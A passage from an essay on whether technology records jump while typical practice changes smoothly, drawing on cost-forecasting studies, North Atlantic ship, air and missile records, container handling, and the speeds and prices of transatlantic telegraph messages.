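Most products on sale were far from the frontier, and the gap tended to grow. In 179 of the 204 capabilities, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median product was larger at the end of the series than at the start, typically by a factor of about 2.4. The study also shows that a frontier can move in steps even when it consists of ordinary commercial products, so one-offs are only one source of jumps. Without sales figures, it cannot show whether the products buyers used improved more smoothly.

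### How smooth costs have been

Costs are closer to what users experience, and researchers have collected far more data on them. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested several formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting costs from a past date using only earlier data, then comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. The formulas included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative production, like the experience curve described above.

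Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Later, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

Smooth trends can still be hard to predict precisely. In forecasts by Nagy and colleagues, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 percentage points for each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The typical error was a factor of two for 2020, giving a range of 3 to 12 cents, and a factor of about five for 2030, giving a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

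Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put a similar collection of data into a form that allows a direct comparison with discontinuities. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were falling by a statistically significant amount. In their basic model, each year's cost is

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

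The model is called a random walk with drift. A lucky year is not cancelled out later: the next year's progress starts from wherever cost has got to. K, the standard deviation of the shocks, measures how bumpy a technology's progress is. Faster-improving technologies were also bumpier, roughly according to

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

where both quantities are in natural logarithms, so that 0.10 means roughly 10 per cent. A technology that improves by 10 per cent a year therefore has a K of about 0.096, and in about two years out of three its cost would change by somewhere between nothing and a fall of 20 per cent.

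Forecasting errors grow because shocks accumulate and because nobody knows the true average change. If a forecaster estimates it from the last m yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

When K is 0.096 and a forecast is based on five yearly changes, the number Farmer and Lafond used in most of their tests, its typical error is about 11 per cent after one year and a factor of 1.7 after ten. Real errors were somewhat larger because good years for costs tend to follow other good years.

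To get ten years ahead of its trend in a single year, a technology whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year must make eleven years' worth of progress, cutting its cost by about two thirds. Based on the same numbers, that is more than ten standard deviations from the expected change, and it would essentially never happen if the shocks follow a bell curve, as the model assumes. Transistors, whose costs fell by 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24, would have to depart from their trend by about 21 standard deviations.

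A slow-moving average can produce "jumps" by chance under a measure that counts only years of progress. The cost of aluminium fell by only about 0.02 a year, with a K of 0.08, so a ten-year discontinuity requires a deviation of about 2.5 standard deviations. Over the 39 yearly changes in that series, the chance of at least one would be roughly one in five. Such a year would look like noise to anybody who saw the whole series, and a careful judge wouldn't call it robust.

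Farmer and Lafond found little sign in their forecasting errors that extreme shocks were more common than a bell curve implies. They found several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is the best evidence that costs usually change without large jumps.

This evidence has several limitations. The researchers selected the data for availability, and most series were short, often with only 15 or 20 yearly points, so an event that happens once a century would usually be missing. Many yearly figures are averages, which spread a sudden change across two observations. The study also dropped technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost in America had generally risen. Cost per unit also misses improvements in quality for some products, such as television sets, which were much better in 1970 than in 1950.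 Finally, the data cover only costs. None of these studies measured the best performance of the same technologies with the same method, so the smooth cost trends cannot show that performance records would have been rougher.

Performance trends can also look smooth. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 technological domains and found a good fit between time and the logarithm of performance in every one. Drawing on this work, Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, concluded that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. They suggest that reported jumps in fast-moving fields may reflect missing data points.

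However, a good fit is weak evidence against jumps. If a century of steady exponential progress included one sudden jump, halfway through, equal to ten years of progress, a straight line through the logarithms would still explain 99.4 per cent of the variation. The objection that apparent jumps reflect missing data is stronger. In AI Impacts' data on cotton gins, two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, perhaps because nobody recorded the gradual improvements before them. But missing data can't plausibly explain the jump in explosive power with the atomic bomb, since no chemical explosive came anywhere near its strength. Park and Magee's conclusion is reasonable for the domains in their data but too broad for technology in general.

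Collections of technology trends cover a limited part of technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count more than 30 domains with reliable measurements of improvement, and these domains account for less than 15 per cent of US patents. Researchers have rarely if ever made such measurements over long periods in software or clinical medicine.

### A study that would test the claim

Each of these collections measures either a record or something closer to typical practice, but they also differ in subject, period and method, so a direct test has to compare both measures within the same technology. It could draw technologies at random from a list compiled without jumps in mind, such as the one Sempere used. Grace lists what a more random sample would look like among the open questions of her study.

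For each technology, researchers would need three series in the same units and for the same dates:

- the best performance by anyone, including prototypes, stunts and weapons
- the best performance that a customer could buy or book in regular service
- the average performance that users received, weighted by how much they used it, along with the median and the price

The middle series is there because of the electronic components. If a jump appears in the record but not in the middle series, a one-off caused it. If it appears in both but not in the average, slow or partial adoption explains its absence there. The record and the average alone would not be enough to distinguish these two cases.

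The third series would be the hardest to build. M'Hamdi and Jeong say their catalogues lack the prices buyers paid, the quantities sold, records of how customers used the products, and the costs of redesigning equipment around a new part. Old shipping registers or telegraph accounts may contain some of this, but the researchers will have to leave out many technologies for lack of data. They should report which ones, because progress in well-documented technologies may be unusually smooth or unusually dramatic.

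Researchers should also choose the rule for fitting trends before looking at the data, and apply it to all three series at the same intervals. Otherwise a record with daily precision and an average taken once a decade would differ for reasons unrelated to technology. Someone who does not know which series is which should judge whether each jump is robust. The study should give the size of each jump both in years and relative to the normal yearly variation, so that readers do not mistake a noisy year in a slow trend, like that of aluminium, for a breakthrough.

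The comparison depends on the technologies in which only one of the two measures jumps. Suppose that among 50 technologies, the record alone has a discontinuity in 12 and the average alone in 3. If records and averages were equally prone to jump, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. A split of 8 to 7 would count heavily against the claim that records are more prone to jump. A finding that averages usually jump within a year or two of the record would also count heavily against it, because the measures would then differ by a short delay, not in how suddenly they move.

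## Transport histories: record vehicles beside ordinary service

The North Atlantic comes closest to providing the paired series that such a study would need. The fastest crossings attracted attention from the 1830s, and the officials who supervised emigrant ships recorded enough dates to work out how long ordinary crossings took.

*Time on the Crossing* (Hatton, 2023) uses those dates to estimate how long emigrants took to get from Liverpool to New York between 1853 and 1913. Up to 1869, Hatton could match 85 per cent of the recorded departures with an arrival. For 1870 to 1889 he had only the voyages of Mormon emigrants, at most 15 a year, so the estimates for those years are less reliable than the rest. Over the whole period, the average crossing fell from about 40 days to 8.

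### Emigrants and the first steamships

In 1838 the steamship *Great Western* reached New York in 16 days. The average emigrant's voyage did not become that short until about 30 years later. Hatton dates the first such year to 1869, although his own yearly figures show 15.5 days in 1867.

The average crossing time for emigrants fell mostly because they moved from sailing ships to steamships. Neither kind of ship got much faster. Steamships on the route averaged 14.9 days in 1857 and 14.0 in 1869, while sailing ships took about 39 days throughout.

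Even so, the average sometimes fell fast enough to look like a jump. In 1857, when 21 steamship voyages joined 85 by sail, the mean dropped from 38.3 days to 32.7. Hatton cites research on slave ships showing that average speeds under sail had risen by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year. If emigrant ships had been improving at that rate, the 1857 mean was 30 to 50 years ahead of trend. But part of the drop comes from the way officials kept their lists, which initially left out mail steamers because the passenger laws exempted them. Some other steamships had been away carrying troops to the Crimean War.

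The change between 1863 and 1864 is better documented, and its size depends on which average is used. The last row of the table weights each type of ship by the number of passengers it carried, using Hatton's counts of voyages and passengers.

| Crossing time | 1863 | 1864 | Years ahead of the 1853–63 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voyage | 30 days | 17 days | 11 |
| Mean voyage | 28.6 days | 24.7 days | 2 |
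| Mean passenger | 33.1 days | 25.6 days | 8 |

Only the median passes the ten-year mark, because the middle voyage was by sail in 1863 and by steam in 1864. But the passengers' mean moved almost twice as far as the voyages' mean. The steam service had not grown, with 88 voyages in 1863 and 87 in 1864, but the average number of people on each steamship rose from 218 to 453. This raised steam's share of the passengers from 27 per cent to 54 per cent. Users can evidently switch faster than owners can replace ships, provided that the new ships have empty berths.

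The price difference may help explain how quickly passengers switched from sail to steam. In 1863 a steerage ticket (the cheapest class) cost about £3.50 by sail and £6 by steam. The steamship saved three and a half weeks, worth £2.53 at average British earnings of 72 pence a week (in decimal money). With lost earnings included, the two options cost a worker on average pay almost the same, so a small change in fares, berths or wages could have led many people to switch.

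Average fares had no lasting downward trend, yet they moved more abruptly than crossing times. By Hatton's index, the average steerage fare fell by 34 per cent between 1874 and 1875 and recovered most of that the next year. It rose by 70 per cent between 1895 and 1896, then fell by 28 per cent in 1904. He attributes some of these swings, including the one in 1904, to the successes and failures of shipping cartels, so a measure of typical practice can jump without any technical change. In *First Cabin Fares from New York to the British Isles, 1826–1914*, Dupont, Keeling and Weiss (2017) find that advertised fares for richer passengers fell roughly in line with freight rates until about 1890, then rose while freight rates went on falling.

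### A range threshold

Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots on their 1919 flight, which AI Impacts puts 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships. A rough check gives a similar figure. According to Hatton, the liner record rose from 8.03 knots in 1838 to 26.06 in 1909, or about a quarter of a knot a year. At that rate, going from 26 to 106 knots would take 315 years, which is 305 more than the ten that actually passed.

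Aircraft got faster for sixteen years before 1919 without affecting the Atlantic record, because none had the range to cross. Early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity.

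The rule for the record can be written as

Atlantic record = the liner's speed, while aircraft range is less than the width of the ocean

Atlantic record = the faster of the two, once aircraft range is at least that width

The record can jump even if range and both speeds on the right-hand side grow steadily. It jumps on the day that range passes the threshold, and the size of the jump depends on how much faster aircraft are than ships by then. If range had passed the threshold later, the jump would have been larger, as long as aircraft were improving faster than ships.

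Speed records without a range requirement support this explanation. The official airspeed record has no discontinuity in 1919, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which covers 1903 to 1976. Its only discontinuity came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, put the record 19 years ahead of the previous trend. So the 351 years mostly measure how long aircraft had lacked the range to qualify, and very little of the gain in speed was new in 1919.

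Running an airline service is harder than making a single prize flight, because the aircraft has to carry paying passengers as well as fuel, fly in most kinds of weather, and make the return trip. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, pressurised propeller aircraft such as the Lockheed Constellation made the first regular services possible in 1945, with refuelling stops in Newfoundland and Ireland. Regular non-stop flights came only in the 1960s, more than 40 years after two men had made the crossing non-stop in a bomber.

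### When ordinary travellers flew

The date of the first scheduled transatlantic aeroplane service depends on what counts as regular. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* puts the first services by propeller aircraft and flying boats in the mid-1930s. Lickorish and Kershaw (1953), in *Rivalry between sea and air on the North Atlantic*, say there was no regular passenger air service between Europe and North America before the Second World War. Pan American began carrying passengers by flying boat in the summer of 1939, but war broke out within months. Airships had also carried passengers until the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. A reasonable estimate of the gap between the 1919 flight and the first aeroplane service is 20 years, or 26 if only a lasting service counts.

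Transatlantic air travel grew rapidly after the war. A news report from January 1950, *Record in Passengers*, gives about 11,000 Atlantic flights and nearly 300,000 passengers for 1949, or only about 27 people per flight. Airlines first carried more people across the Atlantic than liners did in 1958, according to Bowen and Rodrigue. *Air Passenger Traffic Forecasts for 1965* (Institut du Transport Aérien, 1962) gives 2,175,900 passengers by air and 782,600 by sea for 1961. Aircraft then had over 70 per cent of the traffic, as ships had in 1948.

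What did that do to the average crossing? A rough estimate is possible with round numbers. Take a distance of 3,000 nautical miles, with liners needing four days and a Constellation 11 hours, the times that *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* gives. Liners then average 31 knots and aircraft 273. If everyone went by sea before the war and 30 per cent flew in 1948, the averages for 1948 are

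mean speed = 0.7 × 31 + 0.3 × 273 ≈ 104 knots

mean time = 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 11 ≈ 70 hours

Liners took about six days in the 1870s and four by the 1950s, an improvement of roughly 0.14 knots, or 0.64 hours, a year. After subtracting ten years for the gap between 1938 and 1948, the mean speed was about 500 years ahead of that trend and the mean time was about 30 years ahead.

Both averages jumped, which counts against the idea that records jump but averages don't. Measured in years, the jump in mean speed was larger than the record's jump in 1919.

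The two averages differ so much because a fast minority can raise the mean speed by any amount but can save only the hours they would have spent on a ship. Each person who flew gained 242 knots, nearly eight times a liner's speed, and saved 85 of 96 hours. Journey time matters more to travellers than speed, so 30 years is the better guide to what they experienced.

The war also exaggerates both figures, because it interrupted civilian travel for years and made a transition that might have been gradual appear as a single step. But the mean speed would still have jumped without the war. If only one passenger in twenty had flown in the first year of service, the mean would have risen by 12 knots, more than 80 years of progress at the liners' rate.

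Only the part of the original claim about a delay holds up. On this estimate, the mean speed reached Alcock and Brown's 106 knots in about 1948, 29 years after their flight. The median speed passed it in 1958, when air travellers became the majority and the median crossing time fell from several days to less than one. Their flight had almost no effect on either measure; both rose because airlines made thousands of flights a year.

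Fares moved in steps too. Just after the war, Time's *Cheaper by Air* reported that flying from New York to London cost $15 more than Cunard's planned fare of about $360 for its cheapest first-class berth, and that airlines expected to cut their fare to $325. In 1952 airlines introduced a tourist class more than 30 per cent below the first-class fare, the only year-round fare until then. Economy class followed in 1958, at 13 per cent below tourist. The lowest year-round fare therefore fell by almost a third at once in 1952, though aircraft did not improve by a comparable amount that year. The average fare paid must have fallen by less, since some passengers stayed in first class, and the Institut du Transport Aérien notes that tourist fares rose by nearly 9 per cent when economy class arrived.

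Total passenger traffic by air and sea grew steadily through the 1950s, by 10 to 11 per cent a year in the Institut du Transport Aérien's five-year averages. The institute concluded that no single factor, including jets, tourist fares and the Korean War, had been strong enough to affect the growth of traffic for long. Averaging over five years would blur a sudden rise but still show a lasting one.

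### Concorde

Concorde's 1973 Atlantic record of 1,035 knots was a 19-year discontinuity, but passengers could not buy a ticket until 1976. AI Impacts found no Atlantic record from the 15 years before the flight, so the jump may reflect missing data. However, the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, was much slower than Concorde and used a 1965 aircraft. Even if someone had reached that subsonic speed in 1965, Concorde's record would still have been a discontinuity of about 20 years. Only an earlier supersonic crossing would change the result, and AI Impacts could not find one.

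Concorde carried a tiny share of Atlantic traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Canadian Airlines Flying High on Rising North Atlantic Traffic* gives 28.2 million air passengers on North Atlantic routes in 1988. Concorde had 100 seats, and its core timetable in that period was about three daily round trips to New York, two by British Airways and one by Air France, which comes to 219,000 seats a year. Even with every seat full, it would have carried 0.8 per cent of the passengers and raised their mean speed by only about 4 knots.

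Unlike the flight of 1919, this record was not followed by comparable ordinary service. Bowen and Rodrigue describe Concorde as a small, commercially unsuccessful fleet that flew a handful of routes, and since its retirement in 2003 the fastest airliners have cruised at about the speed of the Boeing 707s of the early 1960s. The fastest crossing anybody could book became slower that year, while the all-time record did not change. An American SR-71 spy plane had taken that record from Concorde in 1974 by crossing at 1,569 knots. An observer in 1973 who expected ordinary service to follow after 30 years, as it had with the first steamships and the first aircraft, would have been wrong.

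Ordinary passengers gained in ways that speed records don't measure. The Boeing 747, introduced in 1970, had nearly three times as many seats as the 707, and Bowen and Rodrigue credit it and other wide-bodied jets with helping to push real fares down. They think safety may have improved most of all. At the accident rate of the early 1960s, the traffic of 2018 would have produced about three fatal accidents a day, but there were nine in the whole year.

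### The *Great Eastern* and ordinary ships

Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, Nuño Sempere found that other ships actually took 41 years to exceed its length. They passed its gross tonnage in 1901 and its capacity of 4,000 passengers in 1913.

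Extrapolating from their old pace, shipbuilders would have needed about 400 years to match the *Great Eastern*, but growth sped up and they took 41. AI Impacts suggests that iron hulls allowed larger ships, since wooden ones were nearing the limit of the material's strength. The 41-year figure seems the most useful measure of how early the *Great Eastern* was, although nobody could have known it in 1858.

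The ship was too far ahead of the transport system around it to succeed commercially. Its first American venture brought in $120,000 instead of the expected $700,000, while the company owed $5,000 a day in interest. When a rock tore open the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repair. A ship only slightly larger than its rivals would have avoided these problems.

The *Great Eastern*'s jump in size does not appear among ordinary ships. The steamships in Hatton's data carried an average of 119 emigrants per voyage in 1860 and 649 in 1869. Weak demand partly explains the low 1860 figure, and passenger numbers are only a proxy for ship size, but even the 1869 average is about a sixth of the *Great Eastern*'s capacity. Famous liners also stayed smaller for decades. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the *City of Paris* of 1889 at 10,499 gross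 tons, against 18,915 for the *Great Eastern*.

Speeds under sail had also improved gradually. Slave ships got faster by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year between 1625 and 1861, a rate that would have doubled or trebled their average speed over the period. Hatton's survey of the research lists the causes as copper sheathing on hulls (which Kelly and Ó Gráda, among others, have studied), the marine chronometer, and many improvements in design and navigation. Each could spread from ship to ship over decades. By the 1850s emigrant sailing ships had stopped getting faster.

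Freight rates, the prices cargo owners paid, also fell gradually. Rates for tramp ships, which go wherever there is cargo, fell by about half between the early 1870s and the early 1910s, or less than 2 per cent a year. Like passenger fares, they fluctuated a lot along the way, so changes in individual years could look dramatic. Economic historians such as North and Harley attribute the long decline to better ships and better organisation, and one enormous ship with half-empty holds could not have contributed much to it.

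### Two weapons

The Paris Gun of 1918 set an altitude record 227 years ahead of trend. Its shells reached 42,300 metres, nearly six times the 7,280 metres that AI Impacts lists for a balloon in 1803. Grace's figure of around one mile for the previous record is therefore too low. The gun was meant to frighten Parisians, which mainly required range. Grace suggests that the altitude record may have followed changing demand for unusual weapons more than technical progress.

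The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, was about 500 years ahead in the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. The range threshold is stricter here because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches at the start. Grace calculates that a missile needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest point, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The fastest aircraft crossings were then in the hundreds of knots, so the first missile able to cross had to break the record by a wide margin.

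That also made the jump predictable in the early 1950s from a plot of rocket speeds, though not from a chart of Atlantic crossings. Typical practice again changed later. The successful test in 1957 proved that the weapon worked, but for several years after it, bombers still carried most of the nuclear weapons that either side could deliver across an ocean.

### Do neglected records jump more?

Some transport records rose without large jumps. From 1841 to 1909, while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, the Atlantic speed record had just one discontinuity. It came in 1884, when the *Oregon* put the record ten years ahead of the previous trend, which barely qualified. Hatton counts more than 40 new records between 1838 and 1913. From 1919 to 1974, when AI Impacts thinks crossing speed was less of a goal, the same record had five discontinuities.

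AI Impacts takes this as weak support for the idea that neglected metrics jump more. A plausible mechanism is that unused capability accumulates when attempts on a record are rare. For example, the aircraft that made the 1979 subsonic crossing had existed since 1965, and the captain seems to have made the attempt more or less on a whim.

The comparison between the two periods is poor evidence that neglect explains the jumps, because aircraft replaced ships at the boundary and were improving much faster. The biggest discontinuity, in 1919, fits that explanation worst. Several teams were competing for a large *Daily Mail* prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They were trying to cross first, whatever their speed, so the speed record was arguably neglected. But the jump can be explained without neglect, because aircraft had just gained enough range to make the crossing.

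Land and air speed records were both fiercely contested, but competition did not keep progress even. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* shows that the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year when jet-propelled cars took over in the mid-1960s. The airspeed record's growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year after 1956. Airspeed still had only one jump, equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate, and land speed had none if one straight line is fitted to the whole record. At first sight these counts favour the hypothesis, but competition may only have supplied enough intermediate records to make a sudden acceleration look like a steep slope.

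Warships and tall buildings count against the hypothesis. Navies wanted the largest ships they could afford because larger ships won battles, but the size of British battleships still jumped repeatedly, unless the underlying trend was hyperbolic. Developers in New York competed openly for the tallest building, and two of the city's early skyscrapers were each more than 300 years ahead of the previous trend in height.

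Grace lists the question as open, and these cases don't settle it. A better test would compare the size of the steps in each record with the number of attempts on it, or the money spent on those attempts. The frequency of attempts probably matters, but it is doubtful that "neglect" explains anything more.

Railways have a contested speed record, and scheduled service has lagged far behind it. In April 2007 French engineers ran a specially prepared TGV at 574.8 kilometres an hour. They had shortened the train, fitted larger wheels and raised the voltage in the overhead line. When the same line opened to passengers two months later, trains ran at up to 320. The test speed was below the earlier trend, so it was not a discontinuity. French trains had held the record at 331 in 1955 and 515 in 1990, and a straight line through those two points was already above 574.8 by 2007. Scheduled trains on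 wheels overtook the 1955 test only in 2008, 53 years later, when China opened a line from Beijing to Tianjin with a top speed of 350. (A short magnetic-levitation line in Shanghai was faster and had opened a few years earlier.) That lag is for the fastest wheeled service in the world, not the average train.

### Averages that moved abruptly

The clearest sudden change in average travel speed came in early 1974, when the United States introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour during the oil crisis. Average speeds on rural interstate highways fell from about 65 miles per hour in 1973 to about 58 in 1974. If they had previously been rising by half a mile per hour a year, the drop erased about 15 years of gains. Cars could still go as fast as before, and the land speed record was unaffected. The law was not the only cause, since fuel was scarce and expensive and many drivers had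 their own reasons to slow down. The average stayed above 55 because many drivers ignored the limit.

Slow steaming is a similar change without a law. After the financial crisis of 2008, container lines had too many ships and expensive fuel, so they told captains to slow down. Estimates prepared for the International Maritime Organization put the average reduction across world shipping, relative to the speeds for which the ships were designed, at about 12 per cent between 2007 and 2012, with a 27 per cent cut in daily fuel use. The engine power that a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, which is why the saving was so large:

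0.88³ ≈ 0.68

The rule predicts a saving of 32 per cent, close to the estimate. A few large companies control much of the container fleet, and each could change the speed of all its ships by sending an instruction. The change still took several years, which is abrupt only compared with the time needed to replace a fleet.

Container handling is a more complicated case because even an early version was practical and far better than the old method, at least at the one task its owner cared about, loading cargo cheaply. In 1956, loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost nearly $6 a ton. The American haulier Malcom McLean loaded his first container ship, the *Ideal-X*, for about 16 cents a ton.

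The usual figures for dock labour look like an enormous jump in an average. They give 1.7 tonnes per worker per hour in 1965 and 30 in 1970. If productivity had been growing by 2 per cent a year, that would be about 140 years ahead of trend. But the figures compare loose cargo with containers, so they show what happened at a berth that converted. For a whole port, what matters is the hours needed for all its cargo. If a tenth of the cargo moved in containers and the rest did not, overall productivity would be

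1 ÷ (0.9/1.7 + 0.1/30) ≈ 1.88 tonnes per hour

That is only about 10 per cent better than before, equivalent to five years of progress, because the dockers would still spend nearly all their time on loose cargo. Most of the gain would come only when the last loose cargo went into containers. Productivity would be 3.2 tonnes an hour with half the cargo in containers and 11 with nine tenths.

A port that converted all its berths together could gain decades' worth of improvement in its average performance at once, and a shipping line could force such a jump by replacing every vessel on a route. At other ports, the average rose slowly because improvement depended on cranes, suitable ships, lorries that could carry containers and agreements with the dockers' unions.

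## Communication histories: first messages, laboratory capacity and everyday service

The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for a few weeks in 1858. In the summer of 1866, the *Great Eastern* laid the cable that permanently connected Europe and North America by telegraph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend in the speed of a short message, and the second another 1,335 years ahead. By comparison, Alcock and Brown's flight was 351 years ahead of trend.

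The first transatlantic cable was barely usable. Operators needed 16 hours to send Queen Victoria's 98-word message and ten hours to send President Buchanan's 149-word reply, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer tried a higher voltage, which destroyed the insulation. *Across the Oceans* (Laakso, 2007) cites a count of 271 messages from Newfoundland and 129 from Ireland, averaging ten words each, or about 4,000 words in total. Estimates of the cable's working life range from three to six weeks.

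The size of the 1858 jump depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts used 140 characters, or about 25 words, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. Grace calculates that a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, which implies a crossing of nine and a half days. The table's figures for other lengths use the speed of the Queen's message. Its figures for 1866 use seven words a minute, the middle of the range in Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*.

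| Length of message | 1858 cable | 1866 cable | Fast steamship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 9½ days |
| 98 words | 16 hours | 14 minutes | 9½ days |
| 1,400 words | 9½ days | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9½ days |
| 4,000 words | 27 days | 9½ hours | 9½ days |

At the faster speed of Buchanan's reply, the ship would have been faster only for messages longer than about 3,400 words. At either speed, a researcher who used a long newspaper report as the standard message would have found no jump in 1858 and an enormous one in 1866. The last row has a real example. In December 1866 the American government sent its minister in Paris a dispatch of more than 4,000 words, and *By Atlantic Telegraph* (Müller-Pohl, 2010) reports that transmission took ten hours.

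Between the 1858 and 1866 cables, transatlantic messages went by ship again. The all-time record stayed at its 1858 level, so the 1,335 years measure the second cable's improvement over the first. But for people sending messages in 1866, the cable was an improvement over steamships. Grace attributes most of the eight-year wait to a lack of support. She thinks Cyrus Field, the American businessman who seems to have led all five attempts at a cable, may have brought transatlantic telegraphy forward by years.

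### How news got faster before the cable

Letters and news had been speeding up for decades before the cable arrived. Kaukiainen (2001), in *Shrinking the world*, measured this with *Lloyd's List*, a London newspaper that printed reports of ships arriving at ports around the world. He counted the days between a port sending its report and the paper publishing it. By 1860 this delay had fallen, on average, to about a third of its level around 1820.

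Laakso gives his shortest delays for several routes to London. The final column of the table shows the most time a telegraph could still have saved by delivering the news instantly.

| From | 1820 | 1860 | Days saved by 1860 | Days left to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23 days | 10 days | 13 | 10 |
| Barbados | 38 days | 20 days | 18 | 20 |
| Buenos Aires | 72 days | 40 days | 32 | 40 |
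| Valparaiso | 109 days | 49 days | 60 | 49 |
| Calcutta | 128 days | 35 days | 93 | 35 |
| Bombay | 121 days | 25 days | 96 | 25 |

On four of these six routes, including New York, most of the reduction in days came before any ocean cable could have helped. Kaukiainen credits steamships above all, first on short sea routes and then on longer ones, but mail coaches and sailing packets (ships that ran to a timetable) also improved. Railways began to shorten journeys within continental Europe in the late 1840s. None of these changes happened all at once, and each reached some parts of the world long before others.

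Since these are the shortest delays, they are closer to a record for ordinary mail than to an average. Laakso points out that readers often waited much longer because no ship was coming. On 25 October 1845, *Lloyd's List* printed news from Hong Kong that was between 60 and 127 days old. In 1796, a letter from Richmond, Virginia, took 125 days to reach London, and the sea voyage accounted for only 30 to 40 per cent of that time. Poor inland connections and the wait for a wartime mail ship took up the rest. More frequent sailings would have helped the letter's writer more than a faster ship, but they would not have appeared in a speed record.

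### What a telegram cost

In 1866 the minimum charge for a transatlantic telegram was £20, which covered up to 20 words. That was about 28 weeks' pay at average British earnings of a few years earlier. In August, Scientific American complained in *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"* that a 20-word message had cost £24 because the company charged extra for the date.

Müller-Pohl and Glover record in *Cable Services* that the company soon cut its prices. There were 12 old pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound.

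| Date | Charge | Old pence per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1866 | £20 for up to 20 words | 240 |
| Soon afterwards | £5 for ten words | 120 |
| By 1869 | £3 7s 6d for ten words | 81 |
| 1872 | 4 shillings a word | 48 |
| 1885 | 1s 8d a word | 20 |
| 1886–87 | 6 pence a word | 6 |
| From 1888 | 1 shilling a word | 12 |

The fall to sixpence was a discontinuity in an ordinary price. Between 1872 and 1885 the charge had fallen unevenly, by an average of 6.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a fall from 20 pence to 6 would have taken about 18 years. But the price doubled in 1888, which left it less than five years ahead of the earlier trend.

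Prices could change this fast because a single seller, the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, which owned the first lasting cables, set the tariff for the route. Müller-Pohl describes a pattern that repeated until 1883. A new company laid a cable and promised cheaper telegrams, a price war followed, and then the newcomer joined Anglo-American's "pool" and prices went back up. The Commercial Cable Company, founded in 1883, held out longer. By 1887 it carried half the traffic, and the two sides made an agreement. The shilling rate that followed lasted for decades.

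Whether these cuts changed "typical practice" depends on who counts as a user. Existing customers paid less immediately, but most people had never sent a telegram. In three months of 1867 the cable carried only 2,772 commercial messages, about 30 a day, or 5 per cent of its capacity. When the company halved the price of a short telegram, its daily revenue rose by about 12 per cent, so traffic must have more than doubled, though from a very small base.

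James Anderson, a manager of Anglo-American, argued in 1873 that there was no large social demand for telegrams. He thought people separated by great distances seldom wanted to write or telegraph, and that even a rate of a shilling a word would not persuade travellers to send trivial news. Readers of the *Daily News* replied that the price kept people silent. The rise in traffic after the early price cut partly supports them, though the new messages may have been mostly commercial. The shilling tariff did not settle the dispute, because it was still too high for most people. Müller-Pohl puts the income of a Newfoundland fisherman, who might have lived near the cable's western end, at £70 to £90 a year. The average transatlantic telegram of 1877 had 11.4 words, including the names and addresses, and at a shilling a word it would have cost him between two and three days' income.

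People who could afford telegrams still needed letters. Laakso describes merchants who cabled a brief order and then sent the explanation and documents by steamship. The Liverpool firm Rathbone Brothers limited the orders in any one cable to £40,000, because a mistake in transmission could lead an agent to buy and ship the wrong goods before a letter arrived to correct it. A year after the cable opened, the firm's New York agent suspected that speculators were falsifying news of corn prices, and he soon wished the cable had never been laid.

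### A few messages that changed a whole market

In the cotton trade, a service with so few customers could affect many people immediately. A merchant who bought cotton in New York had to guess what mills would pay for it in Liverpool when it arrived. Before the cable, his latest Liverpool price was usually more than a week old. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes a rise in English demand that had no effect on New York until 9 October, when a steamship brought the news. Merchants then rushed to buy, and prices went up.

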